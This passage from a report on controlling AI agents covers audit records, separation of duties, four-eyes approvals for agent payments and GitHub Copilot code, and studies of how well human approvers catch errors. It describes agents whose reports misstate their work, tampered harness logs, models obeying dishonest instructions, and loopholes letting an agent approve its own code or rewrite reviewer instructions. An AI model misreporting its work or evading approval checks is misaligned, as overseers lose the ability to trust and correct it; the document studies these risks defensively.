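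A mismatch shows that at least one of the two figures is wrong, but not which. The agent may have copied the supplier's number, or the clerk may have overlooked a pallet. AS 1105 requires auditors who find such a conflict to do the further work needed to resolve it. For the company, that means recounting the boxes before anyone uses the parts, and then asking the supplier for the $7,200.

A claim without a record is harder to interpret. If an agent says it sent an email but the log doesn't show one, the agent may never have sent it, it may have used a system that the log doesn't cover, or somebody may have lost part of the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm loses an hour of log entries while moving them to new storage. The paper concludes that nobody can determine whether the agent sent an email during that hour, and it reports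 the lost log as a separate failure. A missing entry counts against the agent only if the mail server's log is complete for the period when the agent says it sent the email.

When the record shows an action that the agent's report doesn't mention, the omission is usually harmless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in several thousand real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A company therefore has to decide in advance which unreported actions matter. Any payment or change to a supplier's bank details surely matters, but opening a file usually does not.

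Auditors work from the claims to the records to test whether the reported events occurred, and from the records to the claims to test whether the report is complete. Zhao shows why a company cannot test completeness from the agent's log alone. The log could be identical for two months with different payments. In the first month, every payment was for goods that someone had counted. In the second, the agent made one more payment, for goods that never came, and left it out of the log. A test that uses only the log must give the same result for both months, so a company can never safely conclude from it that all the payments were good. The bank statement, however, shows the extra payment. Zhao proves the general result on the assumption that independent writers record accurately, but did not test the method in practice.

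Dai and colleagues tested a second record, kept outside the harness. They logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's own record in both directions. After fixing the rules, they had agents make 84 new runs through a small set of programming tasks and altered copies of 66 of the resulting records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and falsely flagged none of the 84 originals.

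Reading a single record closely worked much less well. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, one AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37% by majority vote. Another AI reader noticed 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched originals.

The comparison has limits. When Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and asked it to slip in false entries, it succeeded by repeating genuine sentences from the record. Changing one line of the program stopped this. In another test, they made a harness change failed test results into passes before either the model or the record received them, so the message log contained the same false results. They caught the change only because they had also logged the test program's own result code. All these tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also checks only whether the record of a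 run is faithful. A faithful record of the purchase would show the agent reading "400" on the delivery note, but the company would still need the count.

### Two proposals for separating agents from their evidence

Dykstra proposes conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands. People must state what they claim to know and what they are assuming, give evidence that others can inspect, and list what remains unknown. Somebody must be responsible for each claim, and the people concerned must be able to act on the information and must update it as the system changes. Dykstra calls the result accountable partial understanding.

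Dykstra's principle of decoupled evidence applies to record-keeping. When an agent writes a software patch, writes the tests for it and certifies the results, the organisation has only the agent's word that the patch works. The agent should therefore have no control over the logging settings, the standard for passing a test, the approval policy or the list of unknowns. In the invoice example, the agent would be unable to switch off the payment log or remove the note that nobody has counted the delivery. Dykstra also recommends checking the agent's work against material it did not write, such as tests that existed before it started.

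Dykstra suggests two measures of whether such a scheme works. Evidence linkage measures whether someone can trace each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is the time the system takes to detect that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. An auditor could measure it by cutting off the feed of warehouse counts and timing how long the agent goes on reporting goods as received. Dykstra describes the proposal as a framework and reports no test of it.

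*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) focuses on what each record can prove. Every claim about a record comes with six items: the event, the property the record supports, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it guards against. For the $48,000, the event is the payment and the mechanism is the entry in the payment log. One assumption is that only the agent used that login, and one limitation is that the entry doesn't show whether goods arrived. If the limitation were written beside the record, a manager would be less likely to mistake proof of payment for proof of delivery.

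Brömme also assigns separate agents to carry out tasks, log events, look for missing records, approve records for storage and audit them. The agent that looks for missing records uses a coverage ratio, *C* = *M* / *N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number that did. If the gatehouse logs 200 deliveries in a month and the warehouse has counts for 188, coverage is 94% and the accountant has 12 deliveries to ask about. *N* has to come from a source other than the records being checked. If the company took *N* from its own list of counts, it would get 188 out of 188 and find nothing missing.

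Brömme presents the model as conceptual, does not evaluate it empirically, and acknowledges that a faulty auditing agent could produce a wrong finding with a valid signature. Dykstra and Brömme both make reasonable cases for moving evidence out of the acting agent's control, but the best experimental support comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested only a small part of either proposal.

### Shared logins and unreadable logs

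A service account is a login for software rather than a person. If the agent, an overnight payment program and two clerks all use the same one, the payment log shows that someone sent $48,000 but not who. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the mail system shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which happened without another detail, such as which program connected to the mail system. An employee who wanted to steal could make a payment through a shared account so that the agent would be blamed.

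The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. This helps show who was behind an action, but it isn't always enough. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every recorded action. A useful log entry would therefore also identify the person who gave the agent its task and the document or tool that prompted the action.

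Even accurate logs may be too long to read. The Directorate warns that agents' logs are often large, repetitive and loosely structured, and a single purchase may leave entries in several systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed company whose agents worked across four business platforms. Each action was authorised on its own platform, but in 87 cases the company paid more in sales commission than it earned on the deal, and nobody noticed for nine months. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on such controls, and they don't say whether the company is real. Their remedy, a shared identifier on every entry that belongs to the same transaction, is sensible either way. If the order, the count, the invoice and the payment all carry the purchase order number, a simple program can compare the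 four figures.

Asking the agent to summarise the log gives the recording duty back to the agent. An agent that mistook the delivery note for a count will probably make the same mistake in its summary. Summaries also leave out most of the work. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave an AI model only the agents' reports and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the logs, its answers scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. They also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. If a purchase went wrong, the agent's summary could therefore still closely match the company's purchasing procedure.

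Having a different AI system write the summary removes the conflict of interest but not every error. Dai and colleagues asked three AI readers to label which of their evidence came from a source other than the agent's words. The readers overstated the share from other sources by 18 to 55 percentage points. For the few facts that decide a payment, the manager is better off seeing the original entries (400 ordered, 340 counted, 400 billed).

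## Requiring a second approval and deciding who counts as the second person

Those three figures can prevent an overpayment only if a second person has to see them and approve the payment before it is made, as the four-eyes principle requires. The company has to decide what an approval covers and who may give it. If it gets either decision wrong, a bad payment can still receive a valid approval.

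### The parts of an approval

The agent submits a request naming the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the invoice. The payment system shows some or all of this to the finance manager. When the manager clicks "approve", the system could attach the approval to the full request, the invoice number or only the supplier. The system also has rules about which later events cancel the approval.

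| Part of the approval | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent submits | "Please approve the parts invoice" | Supplier, bank account, amount, invoice number and supporting records |
| What the approver sees | The agent's summary that everything matches | 400 ordered, 340 counted, 400 billed, and who wrote each figure |
| What the approval covers | Any payment to this supplier | One payment of a stated amount to a stated account for this invoice |
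| What cancels it | Nothing | Any change to those details, or a deadline |

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon for running agents. When an agent and an AI reviewer cannot agree on a risky action, the system consults a person, who sees the proposed action, the agent's reason for it and the reviewer's verdict. Eisenach and colleagues warn that a reason written by a model can leave out where a value came from. For the $48,000 payment, the finance manager therefore needs to see the receiving clerk's figure of 340, labelled with the clerk's name, beside the agent's explanation.

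An approval should also make clear which action it allows. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. Its AI assistant, Copilot, can write a change and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before someone merges it into the main version of the code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that, by default, a person must click a button before automated workflows run on Copilot's changes, because these may have access to passwords and other secrets. Letting the workflows run does not approve the change, which still needs a review before the merge. Similarly, a finance manager who lets an agent test a payment file with the bank has not approved the payment.

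### Tying the approval to exact content

Suppose the finance manager sees the count of 340 and rejects the request to pay $48,000. The supplier corrects its bill, the agent submits a new request for $40,800, and the finance manager approves it. Five minutes later, the agent reads an email that appears to come from the supplier and changes the bank account to the one given in the email. If the approval is tied only to the invoice number, the money goes to the new account and the payment is recorded as approved by the finance manager.

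Programmers face the same problem. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source software security, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that a developer can alter code after a reviewer has approved it. An attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge.

GitHub has an optional setting that dismisses an approval if the diff, meaning the exact set of differences between the proposed code and the existing code, changes after review. As GitHub's *About protected branches* explains, the site records the diff at the moment of approval. If someone then adds a commit (a saved change) that alters the diff, the pull request needs a new approval. An approval can also lapse when nobody has touched the proposal, because merging a related change into the main code may alter the diff. If a team leaves the setting off, it can merge code that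 no reviewer has seen.

GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes changes that closed some less obvious gaps. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. If dismissal is switched on, the approval lapses whenever there is a change in the merge base (the last version of the code that the proposal and the main branch had in common). GitHub also rejects a merge that a developer prepared on their own computer if its contents differ from the merge GitHub would have produced. A payment system needs equivalent rules, so that approving one invoice does not release another and the bank receives exactly the payment that the approver saw.

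L3M ties approvals to content even more tightly. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, but only a person can approve it for use. The system then computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and stores it where no agent can write. It runs the file only if the contents still produce the same hash, so changing even one character withdraws the approval. The agent also cannot pass in extra instructions when the file runs.

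The hash also covers the other files that the Makefile includes and the scripts that its commands call. Payments need the same protection, because if a request reads "pay the account on file", someone can change the account in the supplier list without changing the request. The approved content therefore has to include the account number.

Such strictness slows work, since even correcting a typo in an internal note would send the payment back to the finance manager. The company could leave the note out of the approved content, but then the agent could rewrite it after the approval. L3M instead saves time by letting agents act without review when the system can undo the action or a person has limited the action's reach in advance. A company could likewise let an agent draft orders freely and require approval only before the agent sends one.

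Checking that a payment matches the approved content does not stop an agent from using the same approval twice. Eisenach and colleagues note that a crash between an action and the record of its result can leave it unclear whether the action happened. An agent that restarts after the crash might send the $40,800 again, and the second payment would also match the approved content. The payment system should therefore mark each approval as used when it releases the money.

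Jing (2026) found in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that a system combining separated duties, exact approvals and a restricted operating environment cut the share of harmful actions that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

### How software keeps author and approver apart

In 1987, long before AI agents existed, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model of commercial computer security that divided a process into steps and gave each step to a different person. They also suggested choosing the people at random, so that two colluders could succeed only if they happened to be picked together.

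Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, note that under the model a security administrator had to work out by hand which users could run which procedures, a job so difficult that administrators rarely repeated it. The model also barred whoever certified a procedure from running it but did not record who that was, so the administrator had to remember.

Later systems gave permissions to roles, such as "invoice clerk" or "payment approver", and assigned people to the roles. Under static separation, nobody may ever hold two conflicting roles. Software can enforce this easily, but Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. For example, a supervisor may need to enter invoices while the clerk is ill. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but restricts how they use them.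 Simon and Zurko list several versions, which have different effects on a clerk who has just entered the invoice for 400 units.

| Rule | What the rule forbids | What the clerk may do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding both roles | Never approve any payment |
| Simple dynamic | Using both roles at the same time | Switch roles and approve this invoice |
| Object-based | Acting twice on the same item | Approve other invoices, but not approve or even correct this one |
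| Operational | Holding roles that together cover a whole task | Enter and approve this invoice, if releasing the money belongs to a role the clerk doesn't hold |
| History-based | Performing every step on the same item | Enter and approve this invoice, if somebody else releases the money |

Simple dynamic separation hardly protects this invoice, because the clerk can leave one role and then take up the other. The operational and history-based rules guarantee that a second person takes part, but that person might only press the button that sends an already approved payment. A company should therefore name the steps that different people must perform, such as entering an invoice and approving it. Simon and Zurko describe the record that software needs to enforce this, a table showing which user has performed which action on which item. When someone tries to approve the invoice, the software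 checks the table to see whether the same user entered or changed it.

The record helps only if it covers every system involved. *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* (Chadwick, Xu and colleagues) points out that static separation assumes one system controls all of each user's roles. Many companies run purchasing and payments on separate software with separate administrators. An employee could then hold the requester's role in one and the approver's role in the other without either administrator noticing.

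*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the documents that agents read. Suppose a company's purchasing policy requires a second approval for payments above $25,000, and the agent looks up the limit before each payment. A department manager who could raise the limit to $50,000 could get a $48,000 invoice paid without a second approval and without deceiving anyone about the invoice. ContextNest keeps a new version of a document as a draft, which agents cannot use, until a reviewer publishes it. The reviewer must be someone other than the author, even if the author has a reviewer's permissions. The software applies this check whenever a program asks to change a document's status, so a user cannot avoid it by using a different screen or app.

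This protection is off by default, and unless it is turned on, new documents become available to agents immediately. Sulpovar and colleagues also leave impersonation outside the scope of their design, which typically identifies people by email address. Their experiments tested whether agents received the right versions of documents, so they don't show how well the rule about authors and reviewers works in practice.

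### When several accounts serve one person

Comparing the author's name with the approver's works when each person has one account. With agents, it can fail even if the software makes no mistake. The department manager and the purchasing agent have separate accounts, and the agent may start a sub-agent to handle part of its task, such as checking payments, under a third. If the purchasing agent prepares the $48,000 payment, the names differ whether the sub-agent or the manager approves it, but in both cases the preparer and the approver were working on the manager's request.

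Giving each agent its own identity, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, makes this problem worse in one respect. If the agent had prepared the payment using the manager's login, the payment system would have blocked the manager from approving it. When the agent has its own account, the log is clearer, but the system no longer detects the conflict. Separate identities are still worth having, but the company also has to record whom each agent is working for.

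One user might have several accounts, which Simon and Zurko call principals, so they wrote that duties "must be separated between users, not just principals" and proposed grouping each user's accounts. This is harder with agents, because an agent can start a sub-agent mid-task and stop it minutes later, and the same purchasing agent may work for ten managers in a day. The company therefore has to link accounts to people separately for each task.

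The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a case in which false identities were used to vouch for an AI agent's code. A human maintainer rejected the code. An organisation that relies on approvals therefore has to verify that a real person controls each approving account, and who that person is.

### Tracing an action to the person who started it

A better rule is that an approval counts only if nobody behind the action is also behind the approval. The people behind an action are those who asked for it, instructed an agent that worked on it, or changed its content. If an agent gave the instruction, the company follows the chain of instructions back to a person. It traces the approval in the same way, and the approval doesn't count if any chain fails to end with a real person.

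All the approvals below would pass a comparison of account names, because the purchasing agent prepared the payment under its own account.

| Who approves the payment | People behind the payment | People behind the approval | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department manager | Department manager | Department manager | No |
| Sub-agent started by the purchasing agent | Department manager | Department manager | No |
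| Another agent started by the department manager | Department manager | Department manager | No |
| Finance manager | Department manager | Finance manager | Yes |
| Finance manager, after telling the agent what amount to pay | Department manager and finance manager | Finance manager | No |
| AI checker that the finance manager set up | Department manager | Finance manager | Yes, as far as interests are concerned |

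A finance manager who tells the agent to pay $40,800 has helped write the payment, so if the same manager approves it, no second person checks that figure. The manager can avoid this by rejecting the request and pointing to the count, so that someone else works out the new amount. With the AI checker, the rule establishes only that the checker acts for someone other than the person who asked for the payment. It doesn't address whether one AI system can judge another's work independently.

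The rule requires a reliable record of who started each agent. L3M keeps a ledger of every agent and its parent, and an agent's name contains its parent's name, so alice/main/worker is a child of alice/main. When an agent sends a message, the system fills in the sender's identity, and the messaging tool has no field where the agent could enter a different one. A payment system could likewise fill in the requester's identity instead of relying on the agent to supply it.

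However, L3M does not apply the tracing rule. It trusts the person who grants an agent its permissions and answers its questions, and does not require a second person. This suits a programmer who wants protection from their own agent, but a company paying suppliers also needs protection from the person who gave the agent its task.

Work is harder to trace to a person when an agent starts it automatically. An accounts payable agent might begin whenever an invoice arrives, following instructions that the finance manager wrote months ago. The finance manager would then count as the initiator of every payment and could approve none of them. The simplest solution is static separation, in which someone who does not approve payments controls the agent's instructions.

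The rule also works only if influence leaves a record. If the department manager asks a colleague to give the agent the task, the colleague's name will appear in the log, and the manager's approval will seem to come from a second person. An employee may also hesitate to reject a payment that their own boss requested. Tracing cannot detect private favours or fear, but it at least forces a dishonest manager to involve somebody else.

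In the invoice example, the rule helps more against fraud than against the short delivery. A department manager who has the agent pay a friend's company for 400 units that never existed cannot also approve the payment. The finance manager will see that the only evidence of delivery came from the person who requested the payment, and can send someone to count the parts. But if the supplier sent 340 units and nobody counted them, the finance manager will see 400 on every document, just as the department manager would.

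### Why the requester should not be the approver

The department manager knows which parts the department needs and may spot a wrong item faster than anyone in finance. A company can have the manager confirm the order without counting that confirmation as the second approval. Experiments on delegation give a reason to keep the two separate.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report the results of ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. Among those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave their instructions.

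| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved similarly. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make it morally easier to cheat, because people can profit from cheating without asking for it. A manager who tells an agent to "clear all the open invoices by Friday" is in a similar position. The manager has not asked for a false receipt, but may be content not to find out how the agent cleared the invoices. If the same manager then approves the payments, no second person has to check how the invoices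 were cleared.

This comparison is weak because people usually give today's agents written instructions instead of setting a dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is close to the rate among people who had to spell out the rules. There was also no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other humans. The experiments therefore show that vague goals can encourage dishonesty, but not that every written request to an agent does.

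How the agent responds to a dishonest request may matter more to a company. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 followed fully dishonest instructions 93% of the time in a die-roll task. People did so 42% of the time, although they could earn a bonus by complying. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Requiring approval from someone other than the requester brings back a person who might refuse such a request.

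The models in these experiments, which also included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task, added to the user's instructions. A company can't rely on this safeguard if the requester writes the instructions. The experiments also involved small sums and had no approval step, so they can't show how many dishonest payments a second person would stop. They do show that requesters sometimes use an agent to get a dishonest result, so the requester is a poor choice of approver.

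### GitHub's rules for code written by Copilot

GitHub has had to turn these principles into rules for a very large number of programmers. Repository owners and administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. Once Copilot could write code, GitHub had to decide whether an approval from the person who gave Copilot the task would count toward that number.

In 2025, while the Copilot coding agent was still in public preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told users that they could not approve a pull request if they had started it by assigning the task to Copilot. A later version let the requester approve but did not count that approval towards the required number. The current wording has the same effect, so another reviewer must approve before the merge. GitHub therefore does not count the person who asked for the work as the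 second person, even though the pull request is in Copilot's name.

The rule matters only where a repository, GitHub's term for a project's store of code, requires approvals. Anyone with permission to edit the code can ask Copilot for changes by mentioning it in a comment. A colleague who directs half of the work this way has become one of its authors. GitHub's guidance doesn't state whether that colleague's approval still counts, but under the tracing rule it would not.

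Copilot also reviews code. By default, its reviews are only comments, which do not count as approvals. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment alone has no effect on the merge. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the required number. They can do this for a whole organisation or a single repository, and can limit which files Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's.

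GitHub's published rules appear to allow Copilot to approve code that Copilot's own agent wrote. Neither the announcement nor GitHub's guide to using the reviewer makes an exception for such code. In a separate update, GitHub extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot's coding agent, which had previously received only a limited review. GitHub does not explicitly confirm that an approval from such a review counts, so an organisation that needs to know should try it on a test repository.

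If it does count, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change with only one person involved. A developer could ask Copilot to write the code, have Copilot's reviewer approve it, and then merge it, even though the developer's own approval would not have counted. If the developer requested the review, the approval fails the tracing rule because the code and the review both lead back to the same person. If an administrator had set up automatic reviews for all pull requests, the approval leads back to the administrator, who may never see the change. The approval then passes the test of interests, and whether to accept it depends on whether Copilot's reviewer can find the faults in code from Copilot's agent.

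The author of a change can also influence its review. Copilot's reviewer follows instructions stored in files alongside the code, and it reads them from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This lets a team test new instructions before adopting them, which GitHub presents as a convenience, but it also lets a developer, or an agent working for one, alter the reviewer's instructions in the pull request under review. Administrators who allow Copilot to approve changes should at least exclude the instruction files from what it may approve.

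Writing and reviewing can mix in other ways too. A user can click a button on one of Copilot's review comments to have the coding agent make the correction, and the agent can add it to the same pull request. Since September, Copilot has also marked its own comments as resolved when it reviews the code again and finds that a new commit has addressed them (GitHub, *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review*, 2026). This saves people from tidying up old comments, but it also means that Copilot may point out a problem, write the correction and mark the comment as resolved, so a person who reads only the open comments might never see the problem.

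Cursor, another coding tool, has been more explicit about letting its agents approve each other's work. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, the user Reid_Greer reported that Cursor's approval agent was refusing to approve pull requests from its coding agent, even when an automated check had found no problems. The user wasn't sure whether this was a fault or a deliberate safeguard. Cursor's staff treated it as a fault, changed the behaviour, and asked the user to confirm that the tool now approved such pull requests automatically.

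An organisation that wants a second person to approve every change from Copilot can leave Copilot's approvals switched off. If it wants to use them, it can require two approvals for each merge, so that Copilot supplies at most one and someone other than the requester must supply the other. It also has to protect these settings. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that administrators can manage Copilot's review settings through an API as well as on the website, so an agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to change the rules for approving its own work.

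## How well human approvers catch errors and wrongdoing

A company can follow every rule about who counts as the second person and still pay for 60 missing units, because the finance manager may approve the $48,000 without comparing the figures or may be part of a fraud. How well a second approval works therefore depends on the approver's attention and honesty. Researchers have measured both, though mostly outside accounts departments.

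### Bribing two officials instead of one

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether a second official makes bribery harder. In Munich, 192 participants played a game for ten rounds in fixed groups. In each round, a client could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, and the official received three times that amount. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do the client a favour, or accept it and do nothing. If the client sent 5 units and got the favour, the official received 15 and paid 4 to carry it out, while the client received 16, so each gained 11. The public lost 24, which was taken from other participants' earnings or, in some sessions, from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

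In half of the sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. The deal failed if they did not agree after that, so either official could veto it.

Lone officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed in only about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). But pairs completed 47% of deals when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. Schikora attributes the increase to discussion. Pairs were better at working out that a client who gets the favour will pay again next round, and arguments for profit displaced concern for the public in their messages.

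The result is weaker evidence against the four-eyes principle than it seems. A lone official who took the bribe and did nothing also counted as a failed deal, so some of the increase may come from pairs keeping their word to the client rather than being less honest. The experiment had only 28 pairs, nobody risked punishment, and both officials shared the proceeds. A finance manager who gets nothing from the supplier has no such incentive to go along. The experiment more closely resembles two managers who approve the same supplier's bills together for years. Choosing the people at random, as David Clark and David Wilson suggested long ago, would break up such a pair.

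The effect of adding a second person also seems to depend on which side of the deal that person is on. When experimenters later applied the four-eyes principle to the briber in a similar game, it made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

### Lying together for equal pay

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled and reported a number too. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would report a match in one round out of six (16.7%) on average.

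The 20 pairs who played under these rules reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. In half of the pairs, the second player reported a match all 20 times. Another 36 people played both roles alone and reported matches in 55% of rounds, so lying was common among people playing alone but more common in pairs.

The second player in this game is much like an approver, because nothing is paid out until that player confirms the first player's number. Weisel and Shalvi varied what the second player stood to gain.

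| Second player's pay | Share of rounds reported as a match |
|---|---|
| The matching number in euros, as for the first player | 81.5% |
| €1 for any match, otherwise nothing | 61% |
| €1 whatever happened | 41.5% |
| Expected if both players were honest | 16.7% |

Fixed pay roughly halved the matches but did not bring them down to the honest level, which means that some second players lied purely for their partner's benefit. The main contrast between shared and fixed pay held up when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain. A company can apply this by not tying the finance manager's bonus to how many invoices the department clears, or to a budget that the requester also benefits from.

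Dishonesty also spread within pairs. All five second players whose partner reported a six every time reported a match every time, compared with 5 of the 15 others. An AI agent doesn't share a bonus with the finance manager who approves its work, so the manager isn't tempted by equal pay. But the requester using the agent may still offer the manager a share.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have applied a four-eyes rule for decades by having a second nurse check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of those doses, meaning neither nurse was supposed to tell the other what to expect.

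The nurses checked almost every dose, but only 36 (1.0%) received an independent check. For 3,296 (92.5%), one nurse gave the other information about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' records.

| | Errors per 100 doses with a second check | Errors per 100 doses with an incomplete check or none |
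|---|---|---|
| Policy required a second check | 72 | 71 |
| Nurses could choose | 29 | 37 |

The rates are high because the definition of an error covered any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Where policy required a second check, the check made no measurable difference to how often errors occurred or how serious they could have been. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital and cost A$2.7 million a year.

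Almost no one checked independently, so these figures are not evidence of whether independent checks work. They do show that people may not check independently even when a written rule requires it and a flow chart explains it. An approver who reads "order, receipt and invoice all match at 400" before opening the documents is in the same position as a nurse who hears the drug's name before checking it.

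The results for optional checks are harder to explain. These checks were associated with fewer errors, although only 7 of the 416 were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for them more often, so perhaps nurses asked when they were unsure, and colleagues paid more attention to a real question than to a routine check. But the nurses chose which doses to check, and those doses may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not capture.

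*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2019) found only 13 studies to review. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking, partly because most of the comparisons never established whether the second check was independent. A survey of cancer nurses, *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after a double check and 2.98 after a single one. This 29% reduction means one error avoided for roughly every 1,160 medicines, and the researchers who found it doubted that it mattered clinically.

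In simulations with planted errors, a second person seems to help but still misses a lot. One trial randomly assigned emergency and intensive care nurses to check medicines in pairs or singly. In the double-checking group, 7 of 21 pairs noticed the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-checking group. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item.

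*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten double-checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check isn't needed. A finance manager approving payments at the end of the month could skip or shorten checks for similar reasons.

### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Agents that write software or run commands often stop to show the user a short permission request, which the user clicks to allow or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these requests.

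A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing which requests they should have refused. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

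Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading after too many requests, is a common explanation for such results. It could account for the drop from 17% to 5%, but not for most of the failures, because more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Other possible causes are automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, and indifference, since the testers were working in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk. The experiment can't separate these causes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands.

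In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much better performance among people who don't work in software. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of asking permission.

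| How the system asked | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who were asked to review every action approved about 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. The figure falls to 32% without one item, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants approved and many users would consider helpful. Participants took about eight seconds on average to make each decision.

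The comparison suggests that reducing the number of requests may not be enough to make people more careful. The AI model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, among little more than half as many requests, and people still approved 46% of those actions. Those who set their own rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so an approver's sense of control is no guide to how much they catch. However, eighteen requests are too few to test what happens after hundreds, and Yan assigned some participants to the rule-setting group after the original random assignment had ended.

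Reported accidents suggest that user review fails when requests are uninformative as well as when they are too numerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user saw a request that gave too little information to judge, such as a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents were not shown. Some cases involved both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in working products are a single-line raw command. The equivalent in accounts would be a request that contained only "Pay invoice 1182?"

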